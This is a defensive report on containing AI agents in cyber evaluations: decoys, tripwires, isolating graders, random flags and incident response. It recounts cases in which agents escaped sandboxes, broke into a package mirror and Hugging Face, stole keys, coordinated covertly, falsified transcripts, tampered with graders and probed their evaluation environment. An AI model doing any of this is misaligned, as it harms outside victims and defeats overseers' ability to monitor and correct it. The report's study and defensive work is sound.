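Several agents are also easier to catch than one if they choose independently. Even if each has only a 29 percent chance of setting off an alert, ten agents have a 97 percent chance of setting off at least one. But agents that share what they find don't choose independently. If one of them gets a working credential, the rest may never need to try the other credentials.

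### Evidence from human attackers

Some of the best evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa study, in which 139 professional red teamers (people who attack networks to test them) spent a day on a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 of them. Each participant had a separate copy of the network, with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans much as the real machines did but responded to nothing else, so every attack on them failed. The researchers also told about half the participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it had decoys.

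| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported, on average | Time to first decoy alert, on average | Participants who tried to log in to a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | n/a | n/a |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 20.6 minutes | 22 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 11.7 minutes | 11 |

Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, but alerts were easy to set off. A single packet sent to a decoy counted as an alert, half the machines were decoys, and the task was to explore the network, so an ordinary scan was enough. Participants who faced decoys without a warning set off about 12,000 alerts each, and those with a warning set off nearly 20,000. An evaluator could use such a sensitive alert only where scanning is forbidden, which is another reason to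 put the decoy host outside the permitted network.

An attempted login is a better sign that somebody took a decoy for a real machine. Among participants who faced decoys, 73 percent of the unwarned tried to log in to one, compared with 37 percent of the warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to slower progress, since the warned participants kept setting off other alerts all day. But some of them may have become more careful about where they logged in.

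People who knew there might be decoys were still not good at avoiding them. The warned participants touched their first decoy sooner than the unwarned ones, apparently because some went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. An attacker with more time and a reason to avoid detection would probably do better, because participants had one day for a job that more than half of them said usually takes a week or longer, and they faced no penalty for being noticed.

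It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI agents. An agent that scans a network will touch a decoy just as a person would. But the researchers attribute much of the decoys' wider effect to frustration, confusion and people's tendency to blame their own tools when an attack fails, and an AI agent may react differently.

### Evidence from AI agents

Ghifiardi tested decoys on AI agents whose task was to export protected records from a mock web service. In a first, exploratory test, a debugging page leaked the real key, while a backup file with a fake key and an old internal interface served as decoys elsewhere on the service. The agent ignored both decoys, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did the same when the old interface offered endless false leads. Each setup was tried only once, but the result fits the calculation above, since an agent that finds a working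 key straight away has no reason to try another.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the agent had found the real key, and ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions with another model:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which it used the decoy key |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | n/a |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | n/a |
| Contains a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

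All of the prevention came from removing the leak. The decoy let the service identify the agent that used it and cut off its access. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but then tried a key that the service didn't recognise, so it neither got the records nor set off the alarm.

A catch rate of 19 in 20 is encouraging, but with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 99 percent. The conditions also strongly favoured the decoy, because Ghifiardi's instructions told the agent where to look and where to use a key, and the decoy was the only key available. An agent that escapes a sandbox will usually have more choice.

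The models were also small, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Ghifiardi could run them on local hardware. Some sessions in the multi-agent trials failed for reasons unrelated to the decoys, such as a model requesting an address that didn't exist. A frontier model would make fewer such mistakes and would probably recognise more decoys. But it would probably also search more thoroughly and test more of what it finds, so it could be easier or harder to catch.

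The agents that used a decoy did so quickly, and the resulting alerts don't depend on anyone interpreting a transcript. In one of the multi-agent trials, three attackers used the decoy key 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. In a separate test on a cloud server, a decoy host running a program that imitates common services reported a login, and the system refused the intruder's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the start of the login. All 100 requests from a legitimate user on the same system went through.

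Other researchers use decoys to keep an attacker busy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, a system that leaves a trail of clues leading to a decoy host simulated by a language model. The paper reports no real break-ins on 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. Ghifiardi found that decoys added no prevention, but that experiment had no leaks left for them to prevent, so the two results are compatible. The AgentSnare sample is small, and a system that allowed break-ins on one task in five could also record none by luck.

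A decoy can also help to identify the attacker. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that release a valuable credential only after the visitor fills in a form or describes a change in writing. AI agents mostly complied, and the researchers could identify which of 15 models had written the answers about 90 percent of the time. Writing style still helped to identify the model when the researchers told agents to give a false name. Evaluators already know which model they are testing, but in July Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. The method might not have identified the model in that case, because it compares an attacker with samples from known models, and most of OpenAI's agents ran on a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

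Earlier decoys for AI agents used prompt injection, hidden instructions that tell the agent to reveal itself or abandon the attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect these decoys to become less reliable as developers train models to resist such instructions. They are also a poor choice in an evaluation, because an instruction that reaches an honest agent by accident could spoil the result.

### Can agents recognise decoys?

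An agent can be very good at spotting decoys if it is told what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test of a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt included specific clues, and in 19 percent without them. Anyone can study how an open-source honeypot behaves, so the clues were probably easy to collect. A decoy that the evaluator builds for one network should be harder to spot, at least until a description of it gets into a model's training data.

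Decoy credentials are probably harder for an agent to recognise than decoy hosts. A decoy host has to respond like a working machine, and an odd reply may reveal that it is fake. A decoy password looks like any real one, so until someone tries it, the agent can judge it only by its surroundings.

However, agents can learn a lot from their surroundings. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified who was running it, worked out a timeline of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names, and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI tried to hide more information after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to learn the same facts.

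An agent that knows it is on AISI's computers may well distrust a file of passwords for an imaginary bank. A decoy on the virtual machine should therefore look like something the evaluator would keep there, with matching names and dates. AISI also warns that stripping away detail may not help, because an empty environment can look like a test too. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to remove every real credential, but the evaluator can leave plenty of dull, harmless files on the virtual machine so that a lone password file doesn't stand out.

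The same study suggests another tripwire. AISI had given the agent access to language models only through an internal proxy, a server that passes requests on. At one point the agent bypassed the proxy and connected directly to outside services. No legitimate request needed a direct connection, so an alert on such connections would have caught the agent without a decoy, however suspicious it was of its surroundings.

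Agents may also warn one another. On OpenAI's message board, some agents tried to stop newcomers from seeing a flag that others had worked out illegitimately, because they believed the grader would disqualify anyone who had seen it. They would presumably have warned each other about a decoy too. The decoy could still work, because the first agent to identify it by trying it would already have set off the alert. But if an agent recognised the decoy just by looking at it, its warning could keep hundreds of others from setting off the alert.

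An agent may suspect that it is in a test without recognising any particular decoy. It may then behave better than usual and leave the decoys alone, or decide that its actions have no real consequences and use them all. Developers can't easily tell how often either happens. In work on whether models knowingly misbehave, Anthropic writes that it can't confidently rule out subtler forms of awareness that a situation is a test. An alert from a decoy outside the sandbox is still useful, because it shows where the agent went, whatever it believed. The absence of an alert is harder to interpret, since the agent could have stayed inside or got out and known what to avoid.

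### OpenAI's planned tripwires

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said it was adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, along with other detection measures. It didn't say what the tripwires imitate or where they are, which is reasonable, since a future model might read the report. It also gave no catch rate, and doesn't appear to have published one since.

OpenAI could measure a tripwire's catch rate without revealing the decoys. In the same report, it promises automated probes that regularly check whether controls work, and continuous attacks on its systems by its own agents. It could instruct agents to escape, then count how many hit a tripwire before they reached a real system. It would also need to count the alerts in ordinary runs, because a tripwire that goes off constantly would also have a high catch rate. If 20 escapes out of 20 set off an alert, the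 true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 84 percent. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent would take about 300 escapes without a miss.

Even this figure would be uncertain, because agents that escape on instruction may behave differently from those that do so on their own initiative, but it would be much better than having no figure.

### Do decoys teach agents that nothing is real?

Surrounding an agent with decoys could do harm by teaching it to treat real systems as fake. Anthropic's agents had already made that mistake after their prompt wrongly told them that they were in a simulation. Something similar happened to the participant in the Tularosa study who identified some of the decoys and later wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." A person who suspects that a machine is a trap will probably leave it alone, but an agent that decides a server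 is fake may see no reason not to attack it.

A few well-placed decoys probably add little to this danger. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the company, the target and the flag are already fake. If the decoys are on the virtual machine or just outside the permitted network, an honest agent never sees them, so it can't learn from them. An agent that sees them has already left its container, and the alert gives staff a chance to stop it before it reaches something real.

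The worry is more serious for decoys inside the sandbox, and still more serious in training. If a developer used the same decoys in thousands of training runs and penalised agents for touching them, the agents might learn to recognise those decoys rather than to stay within their limits. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping evaluation decoys out of training and changing them often. They can also put canary strings in any document that describes the decoys, which makes the document easier to keep out of later models' training data.

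Evaluators can also write rules that don't depend on whether a target is real. They can tell the agent to attack only certain addresses and to leave everything else alone, even if it looks simulated. The agent then has no reason to work out whether a server is a decoy, and the instruction doesn't have to mention decoys.

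## Why must the grader be out of the agent's reach?

If an agent can influence its grader, its score may be meaningless, and the agent has a reason to leave its sandbox. According to METR, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to find out how a grader would evaluate them. Privilege separation can protect the grader from tampering, but it does less to reduce the motive, which came largely from tasks the agents could not solve.

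### What privilege separation is

Privilege separation builds on the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, so that a mistake or an attack does limited damage.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman applied the idea to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. It needs administrator rights to start a session for any user. It also has to read data from anyone who hasn't logged in yet, so one bug in the code that reads this data could give a stranger those rights.

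Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH into two processes. One handles connections from strangers and has almost no rights. The other has the rights but accepts only a short list of requests, such as checking a password, and only at the right stage of the login. A stranger who takes over the first process can send those requests but can't make the second process do anything else. The split also protected OpenSSH against some flaws that nobody knew about when they designed it.

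### Separating the grader in the example setup

An evaluation's sandbox, like a process that handles input from strangers, may come under an attacker's control. The grader should therefore run on its own machine, under its own account, and on a network that neither the agent's container nor the package mirror can reach. The sandbox should contain no password or key that the grader accepts.

The agent submits a flag through a tool call. The harness passes the text to the grader, which compares it with the correct flag and writes the verdict to a results store. Even an agent that controls the whole virtual machine can only submit text, unless it also finds a flaw in the harness or the grader.

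Results should go from the agent to the grader and not back. If the grader answers every submission, the agent can learn about the grader by trial and error. To limit this, the evaluator can cap the number of attempts or withhold the verdict until the run is over. Withholding the verdict may slightly understate what the agent can do, since an attacker usually finds out whether a stolen password works.

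For many tasks, the grader has to examine what the agent left in its container, not just compare two strings. Before grading, the evaluator should stop every program in the sandbox and copy its disk to a clean machine. Otherwise, the agent's programs may still be running during grading.

OpenAI's agents normally shut down after submitting, so they could not watch the grader. But METR found that some left scripts behind that would post a message to the shared board when a program read the flag file in their container. The first successful reports, on 9 July, showed little more than that something had read the file. On 11 July, a script that about a dozen agents had worked on revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader. Another agent considered a script that would have interfered with the grading, but decided that the risk of failing its own task was too high.

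A frozen copy can still contain hostile files. If the task is to write a program, the grader has to run the agent's code, and running it with the grader's permissions would give the agent those permissions. The evaluator can instead run the code in a second, disposable sandbox that has no network access and no copy of the expected answers. The grader stays outside that sandbox, sends it inputs, and compares the outputs with the expected answers.

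A case from OpenAI's training runs shows the danger of keeping answers in an environment where the agent can write files. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send test inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched. OpenAI found that the agent had written files into the environment that held the hidden copy. The agent then obtained the original, submitted it as its own work and received the reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

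### Why grader separation is also a containment measure

ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running in July, was designed with two checks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which the agent receives a program's source code and an input that triggers a known flaw. The agent must turn that flaw into a working attack on a target in another container and retrieve a flag, which is the first check. For the second, another AI agent reads the transcript and decides whether the attack used the assigned flaw.

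OpenAI had left out the second check, so the flags its agents had calculated would have been enough. But the agents had read the paper and spent days looking for a way past a grader that did not exist. According to METR, most activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the Hugging Face attack went into swapping the targets for easier ones, falsifying transcripts and tampering with the grading.

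The attack grew out of this work. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the model could assign several motives to one agent.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |

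The main motive was to learn about the grader for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a transcript of a passing run would also show what the grader accepts. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. By either account, the agents left the sandbox to get a better score.

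Moving the grader outside the sandbox could turn some cheating into escape attempts. An agent that could have cheated without leaving the sandbox would now have to break out to influence the grader.

Separating the grader is still the better choice. An agent that succeeds in tampering with its grader during training learns that this works, as in the software library case, and may later try it on a grader outside the sandbox. Breaking out of the sandbox is also harder than tampering with a grader inside it, and gives the evaluator more chances to notice. But separation won't necessarily discourage a persistent agent. OpenAI's agents kept working on the grader for days with little success, so the evaluator also has to reduce what agents could gain.

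It might help to tell agents truthfully how the grader works and that nothing outside the sandbox can change the score. This would have corrected the false belief behind much of the July activity, but it would also have made the scores worthless, because the agents would have known that a calculated flag was enough to pass. Being open about the grader therefore works only if the grader is sound.

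Showing agents the grader's code is riskier than hiding it. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 percent of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the whole scoring function. On another set, where it generally couldn't, the rate was under 1 percent. The tasks differed in other ways too, so visibility may explain only part of the gap. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer the grader had already calculated.

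### How to design a flag

The agents could calculate their flags because of how the evaluation generated them. It used an HMAC, a hash that depends on a key as well as on the input:

flag = HMAC(k, t)

where k is the key and t is information about the task. Someone who knows the method but not the key can't calculate the flag. In OpenAI's runs, however, the key came from a default setting. An agent suggested this within an hour of the first message on the main board. Another later captured the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one, which gave the agents a method for every task.

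Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for open design: a system should stay secure when attackers know how it works, as long as its keys are secret. Publishing the method was therefore not the mistake. An HMAC with a long random key kept outside the sandbox would have been hard to attack. Including a number unique to each run would be even better, so that two agents with the same task don't get the same flag.

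A simpler design is to generate a random flag at the start of each run. The evaluator generates, say, 128 random bits and gives them only to the target and the grader. At a billion guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about 10²² years. The grader can store only a hash of the flag and compare it with the hash of whatever the agent submits, so stealing the grader's records would not reveal the flag.

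| What the agent tries | Flag calculated from a default key | Fresh random flag |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the flag without attacking the target | Works | Fails |
| Using a flag from another agent with the same task | Works if the flag depends only on the task | Fails, because every run has its own |
| Stealing the flag from the grader | Works, but is unnecessary | Works, unless the grader stores only a hash |
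| Attacking the target through a flaw other than the assigned one | Works | Works |
| Swapping the target for an easier one | Works | Works if the evaluator's software puts the flag into the swapped target |

The problem in the fourth row is common. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the assigned flaw for 157. Counting flags alone would have raised GPT-5.5's score by 75 percent. The agents had broken into the target, so the extra flags do reflect real skill, but not the skill that the benchmark measures.

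A random flag might not have prevented the July attack either. Agents could not have calculated the flags, so they would not have needed to disguise where calculated flags came from. But agents with impossible tasks would still have had no honest way to pass, and they might have put the same effort into stealing flags or solutions.

### Shared services as a hidden link

A grader isn't separate from the agent if it depends on something the agent can change. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this in their principle of least common mechanism. Designers should minimize the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a possible path for information between them.

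OpenAI's package mirror linked agents that were supposed to be isolated. Even before they exchanged messages, agents could see from the mirror's stored files that others were installing packages. The mirror also linked the agents to their targets, because OpenAI's evaluation software could load target containers through it. From 9 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw to make the mirror store their software under the name of a trusted target. If the evaluation had then created or restarted that target, it could have run the agents' software instead. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any run loaded the agents' software.

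A grader that installs its software from the same mirror would be exposed in the same way. Graders and targets should get their software from a separate store that the agents' network can't reach. The evaluator can also request software by its content hash instead of its name. A substituted version would have a different hash, so the evaluation would not load it.

The agents shared one login for the mirror, so OpenAI could not revoke it for one misbehaving agent without cutting off the others. On 26 June, starting from this login, agents also gained administrator rights through a flaw in the mirror that individual logins would not have fixed.

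Individual logins are also not enough if the service still mixes everyone's data. After OpenAI removed the shared login, the agents built a new message board. METR explains that the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the service isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

An evaluator could cut this link by giving each run its own prefilled, read-only copy of an approved set of packages. A shared mirror that downloads packages on request is riskier, even if agents can't upload anything, because an agent's requests can leave traces that other agents can read. Separate copies use more storage and sometimes lack a package that an agent needs, but the evaluator can add it before the next run. OpenAI went further and removed the mirror from this research environment after the incident.

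### When the grader is a model

Evaluators often use a language model for judgements that are hard to reduce to a fixed rule, such as whether an attack used the assigned flaw. Running the model on a separate machine protects its software, but it still has to read text the agent wrote, which may persuade or mislead it. The agent could claim to have used the right method, or include instructions addressed to the grader.

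OpenAI found that its agents sometimes printed output intended to fool the grader and also tried to put malicious code into the evaluator's container. No model was grading these runs, so the incident can't show whether the misleading text would have worked.

Wang and colleagues tested their model graders more carefully than most. Two of the researchers labelled 58 successful attacks by hand and found that 30 had used the assigned flaw and 28 had not. A grader based on GPT-5.5 agreed with all 58 labels. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.6, made two mistakes, both times accepting an attack that had used a different flaw. In the main experiments, both graders judged most results, and people settled the disagreements, which arose in 19 of 313 cases.

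These results are good, though even 58 out of 58 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 94 percent. The Claude-based grader was also the only grader used on the Mythos Preview runs. If it wrongly accepts 2 in 28 attacks that used another flaw, about five of that model's 157 successes may be mistakes. A larger concern is that the test measured accuracy on a sample of existing transcripts. A grader could do well on those and still be easy to fool with a transcript written to deceive it or one that contains falsified tool calls.

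Evaluators can rely less on the agent's account by rerunning the attack. For ExploitGym, they could run the submitted attack against two fresh targets, one with the assigned flaw and one with that flaw repaired. The benchmark already includes the repairs, which it hides from agents by default. If the attack works on both targets, it almost certainly didn't need the assigned flaw. If it works only on the unrepaired target, that is good but not conclusive evidence that it used the flaw, because a repair can change the program enough to break an unrelated attack.

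The model grader would then handle only the unclear cases. It should have only the tools and credentials it needs, so that an agent that manages to sway it gains no more than a wrong verdict.

### Checking that tasks are solvable

An agent given an impossible task can only fail or cheat, even if the grader is perfect. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of ExploitGym, so if OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents spread evenly over the benchmark, about 4,400 would have been given one of them.

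More than 198 tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate 30 to 40 percent, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's July setup checked only the flag. If its other runs did the same, its models may have found another way in on some of the 700 tasks they had "solved".

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible, and that they don't have a working attack for every task because such attacks are so hard to write. Models can't have memorised solutions that nobody has published, but without a working attack, the evaluator can't tell a very hard task from a broken one.

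Dropping the 198 tasks would make the benchmark safer but less useful, because a stronger model might solve some of them, and those would be the most informative results. An evaluator could instead run the tasks with known solutions first, then the unsolved ones in small batches, with no package mirror and closer monitoring. If an agent with an unsolved task started looking for a way out of the sandbox, it would then have fewer other agents to recruit.

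Quicker checks can catch tasks that are broken for simpler reasons. Before each run, the evaluator can confirm that the target is running and that the agent's container can reach it, which would have caught the fault in the o1-preview test of 2024. If a task has a known solution, the evaluator can run it and confirm that the grader accepts it. The evaluator can also confirm that the grader rejects an empty submission. This last check is worth doing because Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a popular benchmark.

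Agents also need an honest way to stop. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended a run early after deciding that the flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task, with a two-hour limit. It solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, so some of those decisions were probably wrong. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's full capability therefore has a reason to encourage persistence, and OpenAI's experimental model had been trained to persist.

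One compromise is to let the agent report that a task seems impossible and to record this separately from an ordinary failure. The evaluator could check how reliable these reports are by including a few targets where the assigned flaw has already been repaired. If honest reports earned some credit, an agent with an impossible task would risk losing that credit by cheating.

Many of the agents in July thought they had nothing to lose. Those that had seen a calculated flag already expected to be disqualified, and METR found that other agents used this expectation to recruit them for risky experiments. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after concluding that its own chances were "maybe already near zero".

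## What should happen once an alarm is raised?

Monitors and tripwires only produce alerts, which somebody has to act on. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the company's own agents and let the evaluation continue. A month later AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert. Responders at both organisations knew that agents were doing something they shouldn't, so the main difference was that AISI decided to stop.

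### The standard procedure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on handling computer break-ins. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), groups the work into six functions. Govern, identify and protect are mostly preparation, such as assigning authority and keeping an inventory of systems. Detect, respond and recover deal with the incident itself, and organizations use the lessons to improve their preparation.

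For an evaluation of AI agents, this translates into roughly the following steps:

1. Decide, before any run starts, who may stop one.
2. Pause or kill the affected runs.
3. Cut egress.
4. Preserve the evidence.
5. Revoke every credential the agents used or could have read.
6. Search other runs for the same behaviour.
7. Warn outsiders who may be affected.
8. Remove what the agents left behind.
9. Approve a restart.

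The order is flexible. If an agent has stolen a working password from another company, the warning shouldn't wait until the search is finished.

Some parts of incident response are easier when the intruder is the evaluator's own test subject. The evaluator can stop the harness, after which the agent can't notice or react, whereas a company can only block a human hacker, who may notice and start destroying evidence. The evaluator also has a transcript of what the agent did and, often, why.

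Other parts of incident response are harder. Responders expect hacking in a hacking test, so they can easily dismiss an alert as part of the test. Hundreds of other agents may be doing the same thing. What one agent learns can reach later agents through files it leaves behind or through training. The victims may be outsiders who don't know that anything has happened.

### Who may stop a run?

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. Tracing the port sweep to ExploitGym may have seemed to settle the matter, since agents in that evaluation were supposed to hack, though only their assigned targets and not the package mirror. On 29 June, agents first ran commands through scripts they had installed on the mirror, which gave them lasting control of it.

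A simple calculation suggests that the threshold for stopping should be low. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, L the loss if it is real and the run continues, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

pL > C, or p > C/L

If a lost day of evaluation costs $50,000 and a break-in at another company costs $10 million, the threshold for stopping is 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, but a break-in could easily cost hundreds of times as much as a lost day. If only one in 250 of a monitor's alarms is right (0.4 percent), an unchecked alarm falls just short of the threshold, so a person should look at it first. By the time OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the mirror to move through the network, the probability was far above any sensible threshold.

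AISI had an easier decision than OpenAI because its staff had found a malicious change proposed to a real software project, whereas OpenAI's responders had seen activity only inside the company's own network. For AISI, stopping also meant losing only 122 runs. It ended the runs and also disabled internal access to its most capable models while it investigated.

The on-call person should be able to stop a run without asking anyone, but should need a more senior person's approval to let a suspicious one continue. Otherwise, the easiest choice at a weekend is to let it run. All three of OpenAI's automatic alerts came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The last arrived at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where the company is based.

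### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Pausing the agent is usually a better first step than killing it. Pausing the harness stops the agent from taking further steps and leaves its sandbox as it was. The evaluator can then cut the sandbox's network connections, copy the virtual machine's memory and disk, and shut it down. Shutting it down first would lose whatever existed only in memory, such as running programs and the keys they were using. But if the agent is attacking somebody, cutting the connection matters more than getting a perfect copy.

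Pausing the agent doesn't pause programs it has started elsewhere, and blocking outbound traffic may not close every opening. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents also created load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. These may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to outsiders. On 20 July OpenAI at first blocked all outbound traffic from the research workloads, and it added controls to stop anyone from creating such openings again.

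OpenAI's timeline records that programs and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 UTC that day, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but not whether agents or staff deleted them. An early copy of the evidence could help settle such a question, and people outside the company may also need the answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

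Responders also need AI tools that can analyze the evidence without being blocked by safety filters. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, filters on proprietary models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its forensic analysis, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. METR also ran into OpenAI's cyber filters, until OpenAI gave it a version of the model without them. Evaluators should arrange this access before an incident.

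### Credentials and leftovers

OpenAI's clean-up of 5 and 6 July dealt with the credentials and the flaw that agents had used until then. But the agents found other flaws, and on 13 July they stole the key the mirror used to sign its login tokens. Anyone with such a key can create new administrator logins, so deleting accounts created with the key doesn't help until somebody replaces it.

Nobody replaced the stolen key material in time. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found it, along with code for using it, in a part of the mirror's storage that anyone on that network could read without logging in. These agents gained administrator access without repeating the break-in that earlier agents had carried out six days before. In an ordinary intrusion, leftover files mainly help the same attacker return, but here they helped a new attacker get in.

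In the clean-up on 20 July, OpenAI ended six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. It also began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Rebuilding is more reliable than deleting, because missing just one of the 22 accounts would have left a way back in.

Agents had also stored files publicly on a service outside OpenAI, and the company preserved these files before removing them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, which was urgent because later agents had already found and followed earlier agents' instructions. The evaluator should keep copies of everything it removes, in storage that no agent can read.

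Cleanup may have to include the model itself. OpenAI had trained its experimental model while the message board and the route to the internet were open, so the model may have learned to look for both. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. It then found another, rarely used version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An up-to-date inventory of where each version runs, which NIST would count as preparation, could have shortened the delay.

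### Searching other runs

One bad run is a reason to search all similar runs, including finished ones. Anthropic's review began as such a search, and the company stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, one day before it confirmed an incident. A one-day pause does very little harm, so there was little reason to wait for confirmation.

The search should start with whatever the agents had in common, such as a shared service or an account name. At OpenAI, searching for every agent that had used the message board worked far better than searching for signs of the intrusion. A search on 27 June for other agents using the mirror to exchange notes might have turned up the May activity, which an internal team had already noticed. That would have given the responders evidence of a pattern lasting weeks and a much stronger reason to stop.

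An evaluator can also turn what it finds into a new test. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests of the behaviours involved, including a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution inside the permitted scope. Such a test can show whether a new model behaves better in a known situation, but the next incident may happen in a different one.

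### Warning outsiders

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about the stolen credentials, it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The two companies made the connection by comparing details, including an account on an outside service that both had come across. A useful warning therefore includes specific credentials, addresses and times.

Anthropic took longer, notifying the affected organisations four days after its review began. The delay probably made little difference because the oldest incident was about three months old, though the stolen credentials may still have worked. Four days would be far too long in a live intrusion. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents took less than half an hour to get secrets from Hugging Face's servers and share them.

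Delay also wastes the victim's time. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI told Business Standard that it had also communicated with law enforcement. Without OpenAI's disclosure, investigators might have kept looking for a human criminal.

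People other than the victims may also need to be warned. OpenAI reported the first serious flaw in the mirror software to its maker on 6 July because other companies that use the software could have had the same problem. AISI notified both GitHub and the GitHub users its agents had interacted with. Anthropic told the team behind PyPI about the malicious package, although PyPI's own systems had removed it long before.

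### When is it safe to restart?

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next morning. The company had repaired the mirror but left the impossible tasks in place, and a shared service still stood between the agents and the internet.

Before restarting the evaluation, the evaluator should fix the flaw that the agent used, have other agents attack the repaired system, check that the monitors detect the attacks, and repair or remove the tasks that provoked the behaviour. Someone who doesn't depend on the evaluation's results should approve the restart, because the team running it will usually have a deadline.

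OpenAI was more careful the second time. It removed the mirror from the research environment and blocked ExploitGym from running. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations could not resume automatically. Each use of a model from the affected family needs separate approval, with conditions on network access, prompts and monitoring.

### The new rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying report from its chain-of-thought monitors. The most serious alerts, such as those about a violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and should pause it unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

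Under the pause rule, someone has to make the case for continuing, rather than for stopping as before. This could have mattered a great deal on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so with both limits in force the pause would have come by 13:03, before the agents began reading OpenAI's store of 956 secrets at around 14:43. However, that alert came from a security tool rather than a chain-of-thought monitor, so the company would have to apply the same limits to both.

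It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June, because that depends on what counts as a false alarm. Staff could have closed the case by saying that the port sweep was real but expected in a hacking test. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that always require escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both occurred on 27 June, so the list would probably have helped more than the time limit.

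OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time. Another planned tool would halt every run of a given task, agent or workload type at once. Automatic termination makes sense because a false alarm that ends one run does almost no harm. Ending the whole evaluation is more disruptive, but may be necessary if the agents can communicate. The shutdown system needs credentials that the agents can't reach. On 19 July, agents took over part of the evaluation's own infrastructure and read credentials for a security monitoring tool.

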